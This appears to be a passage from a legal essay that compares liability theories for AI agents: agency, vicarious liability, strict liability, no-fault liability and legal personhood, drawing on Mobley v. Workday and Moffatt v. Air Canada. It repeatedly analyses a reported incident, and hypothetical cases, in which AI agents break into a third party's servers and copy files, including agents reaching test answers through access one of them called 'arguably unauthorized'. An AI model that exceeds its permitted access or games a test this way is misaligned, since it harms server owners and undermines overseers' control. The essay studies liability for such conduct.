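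### The vendor as agent in Mobley v. Workday

A company can be an agent even though its software cannot. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through it and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

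The federal discrimination statutes mostly apply to employers, but they define an employer to include "any agent" of one. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let discrimination claims against Workday proceed on the theory that it was an agent of its customers. Those customers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to Workday's software, which recommended some applicants and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employer's criteria. Lin saw no legal difference between delegating that job to software and delegating it to a person who reads applications in an office.

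She contrasted Workday's product with simpler office tools. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet, removes everyone over forty and emails the rejections, the companies behind the spreadsheet and email programs are not the employer's agents. IDA Pro is like the spreadsheet, since it translates whatever file the analyst opens and the analyst draws the conclusions.

Lin also described a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know, so they have not discriminated intentionally, and without agency liability it appears that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin thought Congress had already closed this responsibility gap by including agents in the statutes.

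The agent in her ruling is Workday, the company. Its program is only the means by which Workday allegedly did the employers' work. An agent must be subject to the principal's control, but employers cannot see how Workday's software reaches its results. Chang (2026) addresses this problem in *Algorithm as Agent*, arguing that a right of control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can switch off a feature, overrule a rejection or cancel the contract.

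Chang focuses on who makes the decision in practice. If recruiters approve nearly every recommendation, the vendor is in effect deciding. A journalist who asked ChatGPT a question and realised within ninety minutes that the answer was false had kept the decision for himself, much like the analyst in case 2. Chang also excludes companies that publish open models, because an employer who downloads one and runs it has delegated nothing to the publisher.

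Workday has not managed to end the case. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed and held that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own conduct on an employer's behalf, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In July she refused to let Workday appeal early on the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

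More than 15,000 people have joined that claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. The company also says applicants described the same results from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

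In case 3, the developer looks more like Workday than the maker of a spreadsheet, because its model decided where to search for weaknesses. But Lin relied on the words "any agent", which the CFAA does not contain. The claims she allowed also didn't require proof of intent, because they were for disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a group. So Mobley's case doesn't make the developer a hacker under the CFAA. In case 4, the developer was doing its own work, so no one had delegated anything to it.

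### An airline that disowned its chatbot

Air Canada tried to use agency as a defence after its chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about bereavement fares. In an email to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Low (2024) quotes the decisive passage. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called the implication that the chatbot was responsible for itself "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. The argument would have been weak even if Moffatt had spoken to a human, since companies are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

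Moffatt still had to prove fault. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) explains that the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires someone to lose money by relying on a careless statement. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. Business Law Today puts the damages at about 650 Canadian dollars, with interest and fees making up the rest of the award. It also notes that the decision has limited authority because it came from a tribunal, not a court.

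The ruling would help a claim against a developer that disowned its test agent in case 4. It would be less helpful to the server's owner in case 3, because the owner never spoke to the agent or relied on anything it said.

### The model as an employee

Vicarious liability would avoid the problem of authority. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on his round, his employer has to pay because he was doing his job, even though the employer never authorised careless driving. Under the Restatement, an employee acts outside his job only if he pursues a course of his own that is not meant to serve the employer at all. A tester who found a password and used it to finish an assignment he was eager to complete would probably still be doing his job. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers to find the answers to a test that OpenAI had given them, so OpenAI would probably have to pay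 if the agents were employees.

In case 4 the employer would be the developer, but in case 3 it could be the analyst or the developer. Chang quotes the Restatement's definition of an employee as an agent whose principal may control "the manner and means" of the work. The analyst assigned the task and could interrupt it, while the developer trained the model and can change how it works. Courts have faced a similar problem with borrowed workers. In a British case from 1946, a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured a man. Although the contract made the driver the hirers' employee, the House of Lords held the authority liable because the hirers could tell him what to lift but not how to work the crane. By that reasoning the developer would be the employer in case 3, even if its terms of service stated otherwise.

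But an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a wrong. If the driver was careful and the cyclist swerved into him, the employer is not liable. A model has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it cannot commit a wrong. A court could instead ask whether a careful human tester would have logged in to the server, which one plainly would not have. That comparison works less well when there is no human equivalent, as when hundreds of agents coordinate an attack.

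### Objective standards for software without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose a way around both the missing wrong and the missing intent. They accept that current AI agents do not have intentions as people do, and worry that companies will escape liability under any law that requires intention. They would therefore judge software by objective standards, which the law already uses widely. A court might ask whether the software's conduct met a standard of reasonable care, or treat its foreseeable results as intended. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the software would be responsible for meeting the standard.

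Under American defamation law, a politician who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If a chatbot invents the statement, perhaps no one had that state of mind. Ayres and Balkin argue that the rule exists so that people are not afraid to speak, a concern that doesn't apply to software. They would compare the chatbot to a defective product instead of a reckless journalist.

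In cases 3 and 4, a court following their approach would ask who could reasonably have reduced the risk of the login. This is much the same as the test for ordinary negligence, so their proposal matters most where the law currently requires intent.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) don't think software's apparent intentions should be set aside so quickly. They point to experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat such conduct as intentional. One of OpenAI's agents wrote a note calling its own access "arguably unauthorized." Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, that note is mainly evidence of what better monitoring could have caught, but under Gervais and Nay's it might also help prove intent.

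*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law, and that the law could impose duties on these agents without giving them rights. If a model breached such a duty, the breach would be the wrong that vicarious liability requires, though someone else would still have to pay for it.

The Constitution also limits the use of objective standards. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that a judge in a criminal trial may not tell the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. So although Ayres and Balkin's approach could make it easier to sue OpenAI, it could not establish the intent needed to convict the company of hacking.

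### Tigers, dogs and dynamite

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies behind the 2026 break-ins to a tiger's owner. He told Tucker that an owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible because he knew what the tiger might do, even if he didn't intend it. Nelson said he might not call the models unlocked tigers, but he thought the comparison was probably a decent framework.

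His version describes negligence, because the owner is at fault for the missing lock. The law on wild animals is stricter. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the physical injuries it causes even if it escaped by breaking an excellent lock. In case 4, this rule would make the developer liable however good its sandbox was.

The traditional rule for dogs may fit better. A dog's owner is strictly liable only if he knew or had reason to know that this dog was unusually dangerous, for example because it had bitten someone before. Many American states have since passed stricter laws. Under the traditional rule, OpenAI would have had difficulty avoiding strict liability by July, because its agents had escaped in May and June. The analyst in case 3 would not be strictly liable the first time she used an agent, but she could be if it had strayed on an earlier job. Pearson finds the comparisons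 with wild animals and children inadequate, but his proposal to protect careless users makes a similar exception for someone whose model has misbehaved before.

American courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. The activity must create a high risk of physical harm that reasonable care cannot remove, and it must not be common. Over a billion people use AI, so ordinary chatbots don't meet the second condition. Testing an unreleased model's hacking ability with its safeguards off is far less common, which makes case 4 a better candidate for strict liability than case 3. In both cases, though, the agent only copied files, and neither the animal rules nor the dynamite rule covers purely financial loss. A legislature would have to extend them before the server's owner could recover that loss under them.

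Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts or legislators to treat training and deploying the most advanced models as abnormally dangerous. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he also proposes punitive damages for developers who risk disasters too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. If a small accident reveals such a risk, the court would add damages that reflect the disaster that might have happened.

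Suppose a test has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost is $1 million, but the developer could never pay the full sum. If the same test has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a small break-in that leads to a lawsuit, punitive damages of $100 million in that lawsuit would make the developer pay the expected cost of the disaster in advance. But a jury would have to estimate the odds of something that has never happened. Courts also seldom allow punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation, the ratio the judge applied to NSO. On a loss of $400,000, that ratio would allow only $3.6 million, so using Weil's calculation would probably require legislation.

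### No-fault liability and its critics

The 2026 essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would apply criminal law as well as requiring compensation. It argues that the one party best able to prevent the harm should carry full responsibility, because a company would then invest in preventing harm instead of in paperwork that proves it blameless. That party would be whoever runs the model, so OpenAI would be guilty of hacking Hugging Face if its agents had the necessary intent.

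Readers who replied to the essay mostly objected to its argument about criminal liability. One said that he should pay the medical bills if his dog bites someone, but that nobody would treat him as having deliberately bitten the victim. Another argued that if a human employee had done what OpenAI's model did, prosecutors could charge the employee but would be very unlikely to charge OpenAI. Neither objection defeats the case for no-fault compensation, which does not require treating the company as if it had a guilty mind.

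A common objection to strict liability is that it discourages innovation. Anat Lior told Drexel News Blog that some scholars prefer negligence for this reason, but that strict liability can push companies to release only their safest systems. A developer that pays for all the harm its model causes can still make a profit if customers value the model highly enough. But many of the benefits go to people who pay little or nothing, so strict liability could stop the release of a model that does more good than harm. Chang is less worried about vendor liability in hiring, because staffing agencies have had to comply with discrimination law for decades without collapsing.

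Another reader pointed out that strict liability would also remove companies' incentive to avoid learning about risks, the problem that Doe's claim against OpenAI raises. A company that must pay for harm regardless of what it knew may save money by researching the risks.

Open models are a problem for every version of the proposal. If whoever runs the model is liable, the publisher pays nothing, and a person running it at home may have no money to pay damages. If the publisher is liable, it is responsible for copies it cannot monitor or recall, which few publishers could afford. The essay places liability on the person running the model. One reader replied that this would do almost nothing to stop others from running dangerous open models, and another expected individuals to set up limited companies to avoid personal liability.

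Compulsory insurance, like that for cars, would help victims when the defendant has no money. Insurers could also charge less to customers who use a proper sandbox. But they set prices from past claims, and there are few of those for AI agents. Car accidents are mostly independent, whereas one flaw in a popular model could lead to claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Insurers would probably cap what they pay, leaving the largest losses uncovered.

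### The model as a legal person

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The case for this is that the law already has persons who are not human. A company can own property and pay damages, and a claimant can sue a ship, which the court can sell to pay the debt. If a model had similar status and held a fund or an insurance policy, the server's owner in cases 3 and 4 could claim against it without proving who chose or foresaw the login.

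A model has only the assets somebody gives it. The developer could put $10,000 into the model's fund, keep the profits, and tell the victim of a $400,000 intrusion to sue the model. Legislators could require a larger fund or keep the developer liable for any shortfall, but then the developer or its insurer would be paying, which they could do without the model being a person. Personhood would also let a developer ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the model as another "person", an argument that section 1714.46 now seems to rule out in California.

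It is also unclear what would count as the person. A court would have to decide whether the roughly 1,200 agents that allegedly communicated in the OpenAI incident were one defendant or 1,200. One reader of the no-fault essay wanted to punish the model by banning it and closely related models from use for several years. Another objected that a business built on the model could then lose access to it overnight because of something a stranger did.

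Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. The law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers, but each acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent can act without such an officeholder, and giving it legal status would not provide one. Gervais and Nay also see no need for personhood. According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary, they separate whether something is a person from who answers for its conduct, so the law can hold a company responsible for what a model does without giving the model any legal status.

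### The comparisons side by side

| Comparison | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as agent in law | The person it acts for | It acted within its authority | A model is not a person, and in cases 3 and 4 it exceeded its instructions |
| Vendor as agent (*Mobley*) | The vendor, for its own conduct | A customer delegated a regulated function, and the result was unlawful | It depends on a statute that covers agents, and nobody delegated anything in case 4 |
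| Part of the company's service (*Moffatt*) | The company that deployed it | Carelessness, reliance and loss | A stranger whose server the agent enters has not relied on it |
| Employee | Whoever has the right to control its work | A wrong committed in the course of the work | A model has no duties to breach, and case 3 has two possible employers |
| Risky agent without intentions | Those who failed to reduce the risk | Conduct below an objective standard | It cannot supply the intent for a criminal conviction |
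| Wild animal | Whoever keeps it | It caused physical injury | Most models are not dangerous in most uses, and copying files injures nobody |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Whoever carries it on | A high risk despite reasonable care, an uncommon activity and physical harm | It may suit case 4, but ordinary use of AI is common |
| No-fault liability for whoever runs the model | The company or individual running it | What the model did, and its intent where the law requires intent | Courts have no settled test for a model's intent, and publishers of open models pay nothing |
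| Legal person | The model, from any fund or insurance it has | A wrong by the model, or only the harm if the law says so | The model has only the money others give it, so it can shield its owner |
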